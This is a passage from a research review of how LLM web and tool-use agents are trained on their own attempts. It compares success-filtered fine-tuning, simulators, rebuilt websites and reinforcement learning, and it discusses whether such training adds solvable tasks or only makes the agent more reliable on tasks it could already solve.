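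The researchers fine-tuned the model on three mixtures of data. Mixture A contained steps from the 58 attempts. Mixture C contained examples for sites outside WebArena, in which the model had invented the task, the web page and the action to take. Mixture B combined the two. The researchers also grouped the tasks into 136 "capabilities" and counted a capability as present if the model completed at least one non-trivial task in the group.

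| Training data | Tasks completed (of 812) | Capabilities (of 136) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 (7.14%) | 21 |
| Mixture A: own attempts | 72 (8.87%) | 26 |
| Mixture B: both | 76 (9.36%) | 26 |
| Mixture C: invented examples | 50 (6.16%) | 23 |
| Mixture A, second round | 68 (8.37%) | 23 |

The best mixture raised completion by 18 tasks and brought a net gain of five capabilities, although the model lost some it had before. These numbers are low even by the standards of the time. An agent that answers "N/A" to everything completes 38 of the tasks. With success rates this close to zero, a capability can appear or vanish by luck in a single run. Patel and colleagues also drew the training attempts from the same 812 tasks they used for the test, so the result doesn't show whether the gains extend to new instructions.

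The second round brought no further gain, probably because the filter was weak. That round yielded more attempts to train on, but a larger share of them had failed.

In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) filtered the policy's attempts for success before fine-tuning on them. The policy, Llama-3.3-70B, attempted 1,516 training instructions on live websites, and a copy of the same model that had not been fine-tuned judged which attempts had succeeded. Each round of fine-tuning used the new successes together with those from earlier rounds. They tested the policy on 473 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of live public sites such as Apple and GitHub, and 53 from a second benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, with GPT-4o as the grader. Some of the training instructions were for the WebVoyager sites, so that benchmark again tests new instructions on known sites.

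| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| One round of self-training | 38.7% | 15.1% |
| Two rounds | 38.2% | 17.0% |
| Three rounds | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| Own successes and invented trajectories | 39.0% | 18.9% |
| Own successes and simulated trajectories | 42.5% | 22.6% |

All of the gain from plain self-training came in the first round. Fang and colleagues attribute it to the policy following the required output format more reliably and becoming familiar with the tasks. The gain varied by site, with success rising from 38 to 62 percent on the course site Coursera but falling from 50 to 34 percent on the sports site ESPN.

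### Adding a simulator when self-training stalls

Fang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of variety, because the policy keeps producing the kinds of trajectory it has already learned. To address this, they use the kind of world model that Gao and colleagues used to simulate web pages. Fang and colleagues use Llama-3.3-70B for all training, without GPT-4. They fine-tune one copy to predict pages, using the pages the policy visited during its own practice.

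The policy then attempts tasks in this simulator, taking up to seven steps on each. Fang and colleagues use only tasks that the policy had failed on the real sites. The untrained Llama model again judges the attempts, and those it accepts are added to the successes from real practice as fine-tuning data. The simulator can draw on what the model had learned about the web before it was trained on trajectories. For instance, it correctly predicted the options in GitHub's "sort by" menu, although none of the training trajectories included opening that menu.

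The simulated trajectories raised success on WebVoyager from 38.7 to 42.5 percent. Trajectories that the model generated without a simulator, an approach adapted from Patel and colleagues, added almost nothing. Believable consequences for the policy's actions therefore seem to matter.

But the 3.8-point gain amounts to 18 tasks, and 14 of those come from one site, the Cambridge Dictionary. The first round of self-training had cut completed tasks there from 16 to 9, and the simulated data raised them to 23. The net gain across the other ten sites was four tasks. The simulator may well help, but this is weak evidence that it overcomes the plateau in general.

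Fang and colleagues also tested the policy on web questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, using the search engine Bing, which does not appear in the training trajectories. GPT-4o broke each question into smaller web tasks and put together the final answer. On the easier questions, the success rate rose from 19.2 to 26.9 percent after one round and to 30.7 percent with the simulated data. On the harder ones, it rose from 10.9 to 15.6 and then 17.2 percent. The gains are encouraging, but the percentages match test sets of 26 and 64 questions, so the total improvement is three easier questions and four harder ones.

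The simulator helped more when the agent used it to choose actions at test time. The agent simulated two steps ahead for up to three candidate actions, and GPT-4o scored the results. Success on WebVoyager rose from 42.5 to 51.4 percent. Part of that gain must come from GPT-4o's scoring rather than from the policy.

### Sites where the policy never practised

Zhou and colleagues follow the loop described at the start more closely than the other web studies do. They first trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.6, a model that reads screenshots, to imitate trajectories from Claude 3 Sonnet, a stronger model. The policy then practised on 13 WebVoyager sites. Claude invented the practice tasks, knowing only the name of each site, and judged each attempt from its last three screenshots and its final answer. Because the reward is 0 or 1 at the end of an attempt, the update, which they describe as reinforcement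 learning, reduces to imitating the successful attempts.

They then tested the policies on 500 tasks from 85 other sites.

| Policy | 13 practised sites | 85 other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, cloned | 14.9% | 9.1% |
| Smaller model, after practice | 22.3% | 16.3% |
| Larger model, cloned | 22.2% | 16.1% |
| Larger model, after practice | 33.0% | 21.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, the expert | 42.4% | 25.0% |

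The Claude demonstrations came from the same 85 sites that Zhou and colleagues call unseen, according to their appendix. The policy had thus imitated an expert on these sites, although it had never practised on them. Zhou and colleagues also chose the sites for their resemblance to the practised ones, such as eBay for Amazon and Food Network for Allrecipes. The test therefore measures whether gains from practice carry over to similar sites already covered by the demonstrations.

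The improvement clearly spread to other sites. The smaller model gained 7.2 points on them, nearly as much as the 7.4 it gained where it practised, and memorising 13 layouts can't explain that. One example suggests that the policy instead learned a habit that works on almost any site. A task on GitHub required a page about advanced security, which the site's security page didn't link to. The cloned policy wandered around the site, while the practised policy searched for the page on Google.

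The written reasoning before each action also seems to help the policy generalise. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, the policy still improved on its practice tasks but did much worse on the test tasks. One plausible reason is that a sentence such as "I should use the search box" applies to many sites, while the action itself is only a number specific to one page.

The gains from practice don't depend on a strong judge. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2VL-7B proposing the tasks and judging the attempts. As an agent, that model completed only 1.4 percent of tasks, yet the smaller policy's success rate on the other sites rose from 9.1 to 13.7 percent. This is good evidence that the policy wasn't just learning more from Claude during practice.

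The starting policy was weak, though, because Zhou and colleagues trained it to imitate all 11,220 Claude trajectories, only about a quarter of which had succeeded. Some of the improvement may come from the success filter undoing what the policy had learned from the failures. A policy trained only on the successful Claude trajectories would be a fairer baseline.

Practice improved both policies beyond what cloning had achieved, but neither overtook its expert on average. The larger policy scored higher than Claude 3 Sonnet on three of the 13 practised sites (Allrecipes, Amazon and ESPN), but the margin on each was about three tasks or fewer, which could easily be chance.

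### Practice on rebuilt websites

Live sites are hard to reset and can block automated visitors, and agents that practise on them can disturb other users. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) avoid these problems by having a coding agent rebuild each site.

The coding agent, which runs on GPT-5.2, starts from screenshots of a real site. It writes a working copy with its own pages, server and database, plus commands that let other programs query the database directly. It then browses the copy, reports faults and repairs them. On average this took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 per site, including writing the tasks. Of 136 sites, 39 failed, often because the copy wouldn't start or the tasks couldn't be generated, which left 97 for training.

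GPT-5.2 also writes about 50 tasks for each site, each with a program that checks it. One task asks for the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio, and its minimum monthly price. The program queries the database, confirms that the task has an answer and stores it. After an attempt, a fixed rule checks whether the agent's reply contains the stored answer, so the reward doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. In a small sample, human reviewers judged only 76 percent of the checks to be correct.

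Chae and colleagues then sampled attempts at each task, kept those that passed the check and used them to fine-tune two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. This is success-filtered fine-tuning, but there are two reasons to be cautious about using it as evidence that a policy can generalise beyond its expert demonstrations. First, Chae and colleagues call the trajectories self-generated but don't name the model that sampled them. They describe an agent that attempts a task and then trains on the result, which suggests that each model generated its own trajectories, but a stronger model could have supplied them. Second, they describe no cloning stage, so the starting point is a general language model rather than a policy trained on demonstrations.

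The experiment does offer a clean test on new sites, because Chae and colleagues removed every site that overlapped with the test sets. They tested on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, and on 220 tasks from Mind2Web-Online, which uses more than 100 live websites. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on trajectories that other researchers had written from web tutorials, and on a pool of existing agent datasets.

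| Training data | Qwen3-4B, WebArena-Lite | Qwen3-4B, Mind2Web-Online | LLaMA-3.2-3B, WebArena-Lite | LLaMA-3.2-3B, Mind2Web-Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 13.2% | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| Written from tutorials | 3.6% | 14.6% | 6.1% | 14.6% |
| Pooled datasets | 6.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 24.1% |
| Successes on rebuilt sites | 13.9% | 20.5% | 12.7% | 24.6% |

Fine-tuning on successful trajectories from the rebuilt sites improved both models on both benchmarks. The gains on WebArena-Lite are small, with percentages that correspond to 10 and 16 more tasks out of 165. On the live sites of Mind2Web-Online, the gains are 16 and 29 tasks out of 220. Training on the pooled datasets came close to these results only for LLaMA on Mind2Web-Online, where the pooled data had an advantage because it includes data from the original Mind2Web.

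The gains on WebArena-Lite were not concentrated on familiar kinds of site. Many of the rebuilt sites that Chae and colleagues list are consumer sites, including several shops, yet LLaMA went only from 0 to 2 completed tasks out of 46 on the WebArena shop. It went from 1 to 6 out of 35 on the system for managing a shop's catalogue and orders, and from 1 to 5 out of 32 on GitLab. These counts are too small to rank the sites, but they don't suggest that the model had merely learned how shops work.

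The model may have learned something more basic than skill at using websites. Chae and colleagues suggest that successful attempts teach a model to produce well-formed reasoning and actions, and they attribute Qwen's decline on the pooled datasets to format problems. Fang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their first round. If a small model often fails because it writes invalid commands, training on any valid commands should help it on every site. Chaudhry's mathematics experiment controlled for this by rewarding the model merely for stating an answer. A web experiment could control for it by fine-tuning a copy of the model on failed attempts that were correctly formatted. Without such a control, it's hard to know how much of the transfer comes from skill at using websites.

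In a separate experiment, Chae and colleagues tested whether a policy could master one site. They rebuilt WebArena sites, let the policy practise only on the copies, and treated the originals as stand-ins for real services. Performance kept rising over successive phases of training, most strongly on the shop and the shop-management system. It also rose more than with Zhou and colleagues' method, in which the policy practises on the original site with a language model as judge. Practising on a copy may be enough for a company that wants an agent for its own website, where memorising the layout helps. But the result is not evidence of transfer to other sites, and the policy may need to practise again after a redesign.

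### What failed attempts add

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin et al., 2024) was an early attempt to train an agent on its own failures. Its method, ETO, first trains a policy to imitate expert trajectories, then has it attempt the same training tasks. When an attempt does worse than the expert's, ETO pairs the two trajectories and trains the policy on them with DPO.

"Trial and Error: Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization for LLM Agents" compares its method, ETO, with a version that only adds the policy's own successful trajectories to the expert data. Both start from the same Llama-2-7B-Chat model, fine-tuned to imitate the expert demonstrations. WebShop is a single site, so its test covers only new instructions. ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, has a harder test in which, for example, a policy trained to boil water must boil lead. The scores below are average rewards out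 of 100.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar variations | ScienceWorld, new variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 |
| Cloning and own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 |

After behavioural cloning, training on the policy's own successes added almost nothing in WebShop and only 1.3 points on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. ETO, which also learns from failures by pairing them with better attempts, added far more, especially on the unseen tasks. The better attempt in each pair is usually the expert's, so ETO doesn't depend on finding new solutions. Its scores began to fall in the third round. Reinforcement learning with PPO did slightly better than the success-only method in WebShop (64.2) but worse than cloning in ScienceWorld, where training was unstable.

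Fine-tuning on the model's own successes helped much more when Song and colleagues skipped the cloning stage. In WebShop, it raised the untrained model's score from 17.9 to 48.4. Preference training on the model's own attempts then added only 2.8 points, and without that fine-tuning first, it lowered the untrained model's score to 12.5. The best version trained without demonstrations scored 51.2, well below the 63.1 from cloning alone.

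A more recent comparison fits this pattern. In *Self-Guided Hierarchical Exploration for Generalist Foundation Model Web Agents*, Yang, Wang and colleagues trained agents that explore a site, invent tasks for it and make the tasks harder as the agents improve. The full system uses Monte Carlo tree search and a form of DPO that compares a success with a failure from the step where they diverge. For another version, they sampled ordinary attempts without tree search and fine-tuned on the successful ones. On WebArena tasks, the two models scored 9.4 and 15.6 percent before this training, 25.2 and 36.9 percent with success-only fine-tuning, and 27.1 and 39.7 percent with the full system.

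Success-only training therefore achieved nearly nine-tenths of the total improvement. Search and failed trajectories together added 1.9 and 2.8 points, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The agents had explored and practised on the test sites, so this result also concerns generalisation to new instructions rather than new sites.

These comparisons suggest that a policy's own successes help most when they contain something its earlier training lacked. For an untrained model, that can be almost everything about using a site. In ETO, the policy attempted tasks whose expert solutions it had already been trained to imitate, so most of its successes probably repeated those solutions. Zhou and colleagues also began with behaviour cloning, but their policies then attempted new tasks on new sites and gained much more.

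None of these web studies compares success-filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on held-out websites. Chae and colleagues leave reinforcement learning on their rebuilt sites to future work, which would be useful because the same tasks and checks could work for both methods. Korniak and colleagues found a wide gap between success-only and critic-based training when robots met new objects, and the ScienceWorld results show a difference in the same direction, but the gap on new websites could be larger or smaller.

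### More sites or better-chosen data

To make a policy work on unfamiliar sites, developers can have it practise on more sites or choose more carefully among the trajectories they have. Chae and colleagues tested the first approach by training on increasingly large portions of their 97 sites. Success generally rose on both benchmarks as the number of sites increased. However, each site added about 50 tasks, so the amount of practice presumably grew too. The result therefore doesn't show that using more sites would help if the number of successful trajectories stayed the same.

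Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *WEASEL*, studied the choice of data. Their training steps come from existing datasets and not from the model they train, so their experiment is about selecting demonstrations. From each trajectory, WEASEL picks a small set of steps J that maximises

Σ Φ(j) + λ · Σ D(i, j).

The first sum runs over the chosen steps, and Φ(j) measures how closely the page at step j matches the goal in meaning. The second runs over pairs of chosen steps, and D(i, j) measures how much they differ, either in the page or in the agent's response. The constant λ balances relevance against variety. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the method starts with the best pair and adds one step at a time. It also cuts each page down to the part around the correct element.

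Researchers trained models on all 52,000 steps of one dataset, on 10,000 random steps and on 10,000 chosen steps, then tested them on benchmarks absent from the training data. On WebArena-Lite, Qwen2.5-7B completed 10.9 percent of tasks after training on all the steps, 9.1 percent with the random steps and 14.5 percent with the chosen ones. Training on the chosen steps took 12 hours, compared with 136 for the full dataset. Gemma3-4B's results ranked the same way, at 9.1, 8.5 and 11.5 percent.

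WEASEL chooses steps within each trajectory, so it probably leaves the range of sites much the same. The comparison with random steps is therefore reasonable evidence that the choice of data matters even when the sites don't change. But the effect is modest, since the chosen steps beat the random ones on the full WebArena benchmark by 1.4 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Gemma.

Another finding by Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues may help explain why self-generated data work well. Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers, sometimes got worse after fine-tuning on reasoning that a different model had written. When they kept the demonstrated actions but had Qwen3-8B write its own reasoning for each one, its performance on unfamiliar sites improved. A policy's own successful trajectories already contain reasoning it wrote itself, so they have this advantage even when they contain no new solution.

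Neither experiment shows whether the number of sites or the rule for choosing steps matters more. A direct test would vary the two separately while holding the number of self-generated successes fixed, much as Korniak and colleagues did with objects and scenes.

### The studies compared

The gains below are not directly comparable because the studies use different models, tasks and graders. The third column gives the judge that selected the training data.

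| Study | Source of training trajectories | Judge of success | Held-out condition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Own attempts and invented examples | None; removed refusals and errors | None; training attempts came from the test tasks | 7.1% to 9.4% |
| Fang and colleagues | Own attempts, real and simulated | Untrained copy of the same model | New instructions, known sites | 33.0% to 38.7%; 42.5% with simulator |
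| Zhou and colleagues | Own attempts, after cloning Claude | Claude 3 Sonnet | Sites with demonstrations but no practice | 9.1% to 16.3%; 16.1% to 21.4% |
| Chae and colleagues | Described as self-generated; sampling model not named | Program | New sites (WebArena-Lite) | 7.9% to 13.9%; 3.0% to 12.7% |
| Song and colleagues | Expert data and own attempts | WebShop's score | New instructions, known site | 63.1 to 63.6 with successes; 67.4 with failures |
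| Yang and colleagues, success-only version | Own attempts | Trained language model | New instructions, known sites | 9.4% to 25.2%; 15.6% to 36.9% |
| Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues | Existing datasets | None; selected for relevance and variety | New sites (WebArena-Lite) | 10.9% with all data to 14.5% with chosen steps |

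## Whether training adds solvable tasks or makes solved ones more reliable

These web studies report gains only in average success or reward, which don't show whether a policy can solve more tasks than before. Suppose a household agent practises in ten kitchens and its pass@1 rises from 30 to 60 percent. If it used to succeed every time in three kitchens and never in the other seven, it must now be able to solve at least three new ones. If it used to succeed 30 percent of the time in every kitchen, it may only have become more consistent. Measuring coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts, before training would distinguish these cases. With 100 attempts per kitchen, the untrained agent would solve three kitchens in the first case and almost certainly all ten in the second.

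If a round of self-training raises pass@1 but lowers coverage, the policy has fewer tasks to learn from in the next round.

The dispute began in mathematics. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single attempt, but that the base models caught up when both had many attempts. On this view, training only "sharpens" a model by making solutions it could already produce more likely. Agents are a useful further test because ordinary text contains few examples of multi-step tool use, so training might have to supply that ability.

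### Fourteen models before and after post-training

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pretrained language models with their post-trained versions. A pretrained model has learned to predict text, and post-training is the training that follows, usually a mixture of imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning. Every model made 128 attempts at each task in three benchmarks. For WebShop, the study used 500 shopping requests and 1,000 products. The other two benchmarks, BFCL and ACEBench, test whether a model can call software functions correctly. The BFCL tasks take several turns, but only 20 of the 770 ACEBench tasks are multi-turn agent tasks.

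The largest loss of coverage was in WebShop, with Google's Gemma-4-31B. Post-training raised its pass@1 from 18 to 40 percent, but over 128 attempts the pretrained version solved 87.6 percent of the tasks and the post-trained version solved 56.0 percent. The pretrained version was already ahead after about three attempts.

| WebShop tasks, over 128 attempts | Pretrained Gemma-4-31B | Post-trained Gemma-4-31B |
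|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training moved tasks towards being either always solved or never solved. About a third of all tasks went from sometimes solved to never solved, and only 1.4 percent went from never solved to solved.

This model is an extreme case, though. The next table shows how often each version had the higher coverage across the 42 comparisons. The numbers in brackets count only the comparisons where the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

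| Benchmark | Pretrained version solved more tasks | Post-trained version solved more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 11 (9) | 3 (3) |
| ACEBench | 12 (8) | 2 (1) |
| BFCL | 3 (1) | 11 (9) |
| Total | 26 (18) | 16 (13) |

Post-training often reduces coverage but also often increases it, and model size explains part of the difference. Small pretrained models often can't write a valid function call, and post-training fixes this. In WebShop, the pretrained version of the smallest Gemma-4 model didn't match the post-trained version's coverage within 128 attempts. Larger pretrained models can already solve more tasks, so post-training can reduce their coverage more.

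### The sharpening tax

Oh and colleagues summarise the trade-off in one number, which they call the sharpening tax. They start from how much a policy gains from repeated attempts, up to a budget of K:

A(K) = Σ [ pass@K − pass@k ], summed over k from 1 to K − 1

S(K) = A(K) / ( (K − 1) · (1 − pass@1) )

A(K) is the average number of failures before the first success, where a task with no success in K attempts counts as zero. S(K) is A(K) divided by the largest value A(K) could take given pass@1, so it lies between 0 and 1. The tax is the pretrained model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's S(K).

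At K = 128 the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 comparisons, but the pretrained model had higher coverage in only 26, because the tax can also be positive when a policy improves. If an agent finds the pan in half its attempts before training and in nine out of ten afterwards, S at K = 4 falls from 0.46 to 0.37. This gives a tax of 0.09, although the agent is now more likely to succeed with any number of attempts.

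In the published BFCL results, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B had almost the same tax (0.075 and 0.073), but coverage rose from 47 to 74 percent for the 12B model and fell from 90.5 to 83.5 percent for the 31B model. The tax therefore measures how much less a policy depends on retries, and coverage is a better guide to whether the policy has lost the ability to solve some tasks.

### What the model pairs can't separate

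The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard interface, while Oh and colleagues gave the pretrained models a plain-text prompt that lists the tools and explains how to call them. They also added rules to cut off the output at the end of the model's turn, because a pretrained model would otherwise go on to generate the shop's reply.

In WebShop, whether the pretrained or post-trained Gemma-4-31B solves more tasks depends on the interface. Within 32 attempts, the pretrained model solved 78.4 percent of tasks with the plain-text interface but only 38.8 percent with the standard one, while the post-trained model solved 54.4 and 52.0 percent, respectively. To judge what a model can do at all, it seems fair to compare each at its best, which puts the pretrained model 24 points ahead. But a developer who tested both models only through the standard interface would conclude that post-training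 had added abilities.

Oh and colleagues also switched off the post-trained models' "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. Switching it on for two models raised their coverage on BFCL, but the pretrained versions still caught up at large k. Making the post-trained models' choices more random usually recovered some coverage, though it hardly helped Gemma-4-31B.

Most importantly, each pair reflects a whole post-training pipeline that the developers don't fully disclose, so the comparison can't show which stage caused a loss or isolate the effect of success-filtered fine-tuning. The term "reinforcement" in the dispute is also imprecise here, since imitation and preference training can sharpen a model too.

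### Reinforcement learning on two games

Oh and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. They trained it on Sokoban or slippery FrozenLake with PPO or GRPO, using 200 practice tasks and 200 training steps. They gave each trained policy 128 attempts at each of 64 unseen tasks. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Training | Sokoban: pass@1 | Sokoban: coverage | FrozenLake: pass@1 | FrozenLake: coverage |
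|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| PPO, adaptive sampling | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| GRPO | 36.5% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 77.8% |
| GRPO, adaptive sampling | 39.1% | 72.5% | 67.3% | 81.2% |

PPO and GRPO both raised pass@1 and lowered coverage in both games. Because the starting model and the training are known here, these results give better evidence than the model pairs do that reinforcement learning can leave an agent unable to solve some tasks it could solve before. However, some of the lost coverage may have been luck. In the ice game, one move in five slides sideways, and a policy that wanders will sometimes reach the goal in 128 attempts.

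Adaptive sampling is the remedy that Oh and colleagues propose, under the name posterior-tempered group sampling. It changes the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. For each practice task, the method keeps a running count of successes and failures, with recent ones counting for more, and draws an estimated success rate from it. The next attempts at that task use the temperature

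T = τ^h,

where h is 1 for an estimated success rate of zero, 0 at a target rate and −1 at 100 percent. With τ set to 1.5, the temperature ranges from 1.5 on tasks the policy keeps failing to 0.67 on tasks it has mastered.

Adding randomness to the policy's attempts is meant to produce at least one success on difficult tasks. GRPO requires a mix of successes and failures within each group of attempts. With groups of 16, a task that the policy solves 1 percent of the time produces that mix in only 15 percent of groups. If more varied attempts raised the success rate to 5 percent, 56 percent of groups would have it. Randomness can also ruin an attempt, so the method depends on it helping more often than it hurts. During PPO training, it reduced the number of practice tasks with no success.

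The remedy recovered about 30 to 80 percent of the lost coverage, and pass@1 also rose. But coverage stayed below the starting model's in all four cases, and results varied widely between runs. In Sokoban, PPO with a constant temperature of 1.5 reached a pass@1 of 57.4 percent and coverage of 64.4 percent, too close to the adaptive results to tell them apart. In FrozenLake, the constant temperature gave coverage of only 68.4 percent, so adapting the temperature to the task may matter more there.

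The method changes only how the policy makes its practice attempts, so a developer could also use it to collect successes for fine-tuning, though Oh et al. didn't try this.

### Evidence that training adds solvable tasks

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its main test uses 100 questions that require two linked searches. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first look up the director and then search for that person. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and a search returns the paragraph that best matches the query.

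Zhai and colleagues again started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions and another by cloning one expert trajectory for each of the same questions. They built these trajectories from notes in the dataset that mark the relevant paragraphs. Half the training questions needed linked searches, and half compared two things that the agent could look up separately. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt. The mathematics problems are a control, because no model trained on them or had a search tool for them.

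| Test questions | Starting model | After GRPO | After cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked searches | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| Comparisons | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |

On the linked questions, the starting model did slightly better than the GRPO model with one attempt, scoring 36.3 percent against 33.5 percent. The GRPO model overtook it at about four attempts and finished four questions ahead. This is the opposite of sharpening, where the trained model leads at first and then loses its advantage.

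However, the evidence for new capability is thin. GRPO gained five linked questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time (two-sided sign test). A checkpoint from the same run, at step 850 of 1,000, solved 78 questions, only one more than the starting model. A variant with an exploration bonus also solved 78, although a hardware problem ended that run early.

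In the control, cloning raised coverage in mathematics by five problems, although the demonstrations contained no mathematics. This also suggests that a change of four linked questions could be noise.

The starting model may also have been able to solve all five "new" questions occasionally. If it had a 5 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt, it would fail 64 times in a row about 4 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance, it would do so more than half the time.

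The difference between the trained models is more convincing. The GRPO model solved nine linked questions that the cloned model missed, and missed one that the cloned model solved. The same sign test gives a p-value of about 0.02. Cloning also made the searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the cloned model used about 15 distinct query sequences on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the GRPO model.

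Zhai and colleagues attribute this difference to the learning signal, because both models were trained on the same 200 questions. But the cloned model was trained on one scripted trajectory per question, while the GRPO model generated about 16,000 attempts of its own in total. The advantage could come from the reward, the variety of the attempts, or much more training. The experiment doesn't include success-filtered fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

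### Whether reweighting counts as a new ability

Besides counting solved questions, Zhai and colleagues examined how GRPO had changed the model. They measured how well the starting model predicted the text of the trained model's successful attempts. The search queries were fairly predictable, and the reasoning between them was less so. They also gave each model the search results the other had collected, to see whether better searching or better reasoning explained the improvement, but the four combinations of model and search results differed by only one or two correct answers.

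They conclude that GRPO shifts probability towards strategies the starting model already used, "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". This is hard to reconcile with their formal definition of a new capability, which requires a task that the starting model can't solve with any number of attempts. If the starting model has some chance of using a strategy that can solve a task, it will succeed given enough attempts, so making that strategy more common can't add a solvable task under that definition.

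The definition is probably too strict to be useful for language models. Ordinary sampling gives every possible piece of text some probability, so with unlimited attempts a model would eventually write any answer. In practice, a model has to solve a task within a realistic number of attempts. By that standard, reweighting can add abilities. For example, if training raises a question's success rate from 0.5 to 5 percent, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 27 to 96 percent.

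The five gained questions may be examples of this. According to Zhai and colleagues, the starting model's first search usually turned up the name it needed, but the model then repeated the original question, made the next query too specific or picked the wrong name. The trained model copied the right name into its next search. This skill would make an agent more capable in practice. Oddly, though, pass@1 fell slightly on the questions that require it.

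### Transfer to other environments

An agent that has learned something general should also improve in environments it wasn't trained in. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports training two sizes of Qwen2.5 in one of five text environments at a time and testing them in all five. The paper uses "RFT" to mean reinforcement fine-tuning, here with GRPO. The environments are WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items, as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (carrying out instructions in a grid of rooms). The gains below are in percentage points of average success over eight attempts.

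| Trained in | 3B model: same environment | 3B model: other four | 7B model: same environment | 7B model: other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +73 | +6 | +58 | +5 |
| SearchQA | +18 | +5 | +15 | +6 |
| TextCraft | +59 | −1 | +47 | +7 |
| ALFWorld | +79 | +5 | +65 | +3 |
| BabyAI | +25 | +1 | +22 | −3 |

Training raised success by 15 to 79 points in the practised environment, but changed the average elsewhere by only −3 to +7 points. The averages elsewhere combine large gains and losses. Practice in SearchQA raised the 7B model's success in WebShop from 28.6 to 47.1 percent, while practice in BabyAI lowered it to 10.3 percent. The gain probably came from learning to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to depend on the list.

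Transfer within an environment was much stronger. When the 3B model practised only on the easier TextCraft tasks, its success rate on the harder ones rose from 2.3 to 49.4 percent. These averages don't establish whether training made more tasks solvable or made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. If the starting model had a 2.3 percent chance on every hard task, it would have solved about 95 percent of them within 128 attempts. If all its successes came from a handful of tasks, training must have made many others newly solvable. Xi and colleagues don't report coverage, so either explanation is possible.

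Training in a second environment usually did little damage to what the agent had learned in the first. After training in WebShop, the 7B model completed 86.5 percent of WebShop tasks, and after further training in TextCraft it completed 86.3 percent. The weak transfer therefore seems to occur because the learned habits are specific to each environment, and an agent can learn several sets of them.

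### How far the results fit together

Two studies suggest that training extends what an agent can do mainly where it was struggling with the basics. The small pretrained models that Oh and colleagues tested often couldn't write valid function calls, and post-training made many more tasks solvable for them. *OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on everyday office tasks. Its model first imitated successful attempts by a stronger model, then trained with GRPO through several kinds of agent software. With a simple interface, GRPO raised the chance that three attempts would all succeed from 21.7 to 31.7 percent, but pass@3 only from 52.1 to 55.9 percent. With Codex, a more complex interface on which the model had been much weaker, pass@3 rose from 35.4 to 51.5 percent. Three attempts are too few to show that any task was unsolvable before GRPO, since pass@3 also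 rises when a rare success becomes more common.

Task type and interaction depth explain less than Zhai and colleagues suggest. They argue that reinforcement learning adds abilities on tasks whose steps build on one another. Sokoban and WebShop are also such tasks, but coverage fell in Sokoban after reinforcement learning and in most of the WebShop comparisons after post-training. In Zhai and colleagues' own experiment, longer interaction didn't widen the GRPO model's advantage on linked questions, which was four with two searches and with five.

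A better explanation may be how much training changed the policy. Zhai and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, but Zhai's team penalised the policy for moving away from the starting model and trained only a small set of added weights. Oh's team used no such penalty. Pass@1 fell slightly on the linked questions in Zhai's study, but rose by 16 points in Sokoban and 37 in FrozenLake in Oh's. Training that hardly makes a policy more reliable is also unlikely to reduce its coverage much. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying the penalty on the same tasks.

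Results still conflict on multi-step tasks that the starting model can already attempt competently. On these tasks, Oh's team measured losses of 11 to 22 points after ordinary reinforcement learning, while Zhai's team measured a gain of 4 points that could be due to chance. The evidence for losses is stronger, but it comes from two small games.

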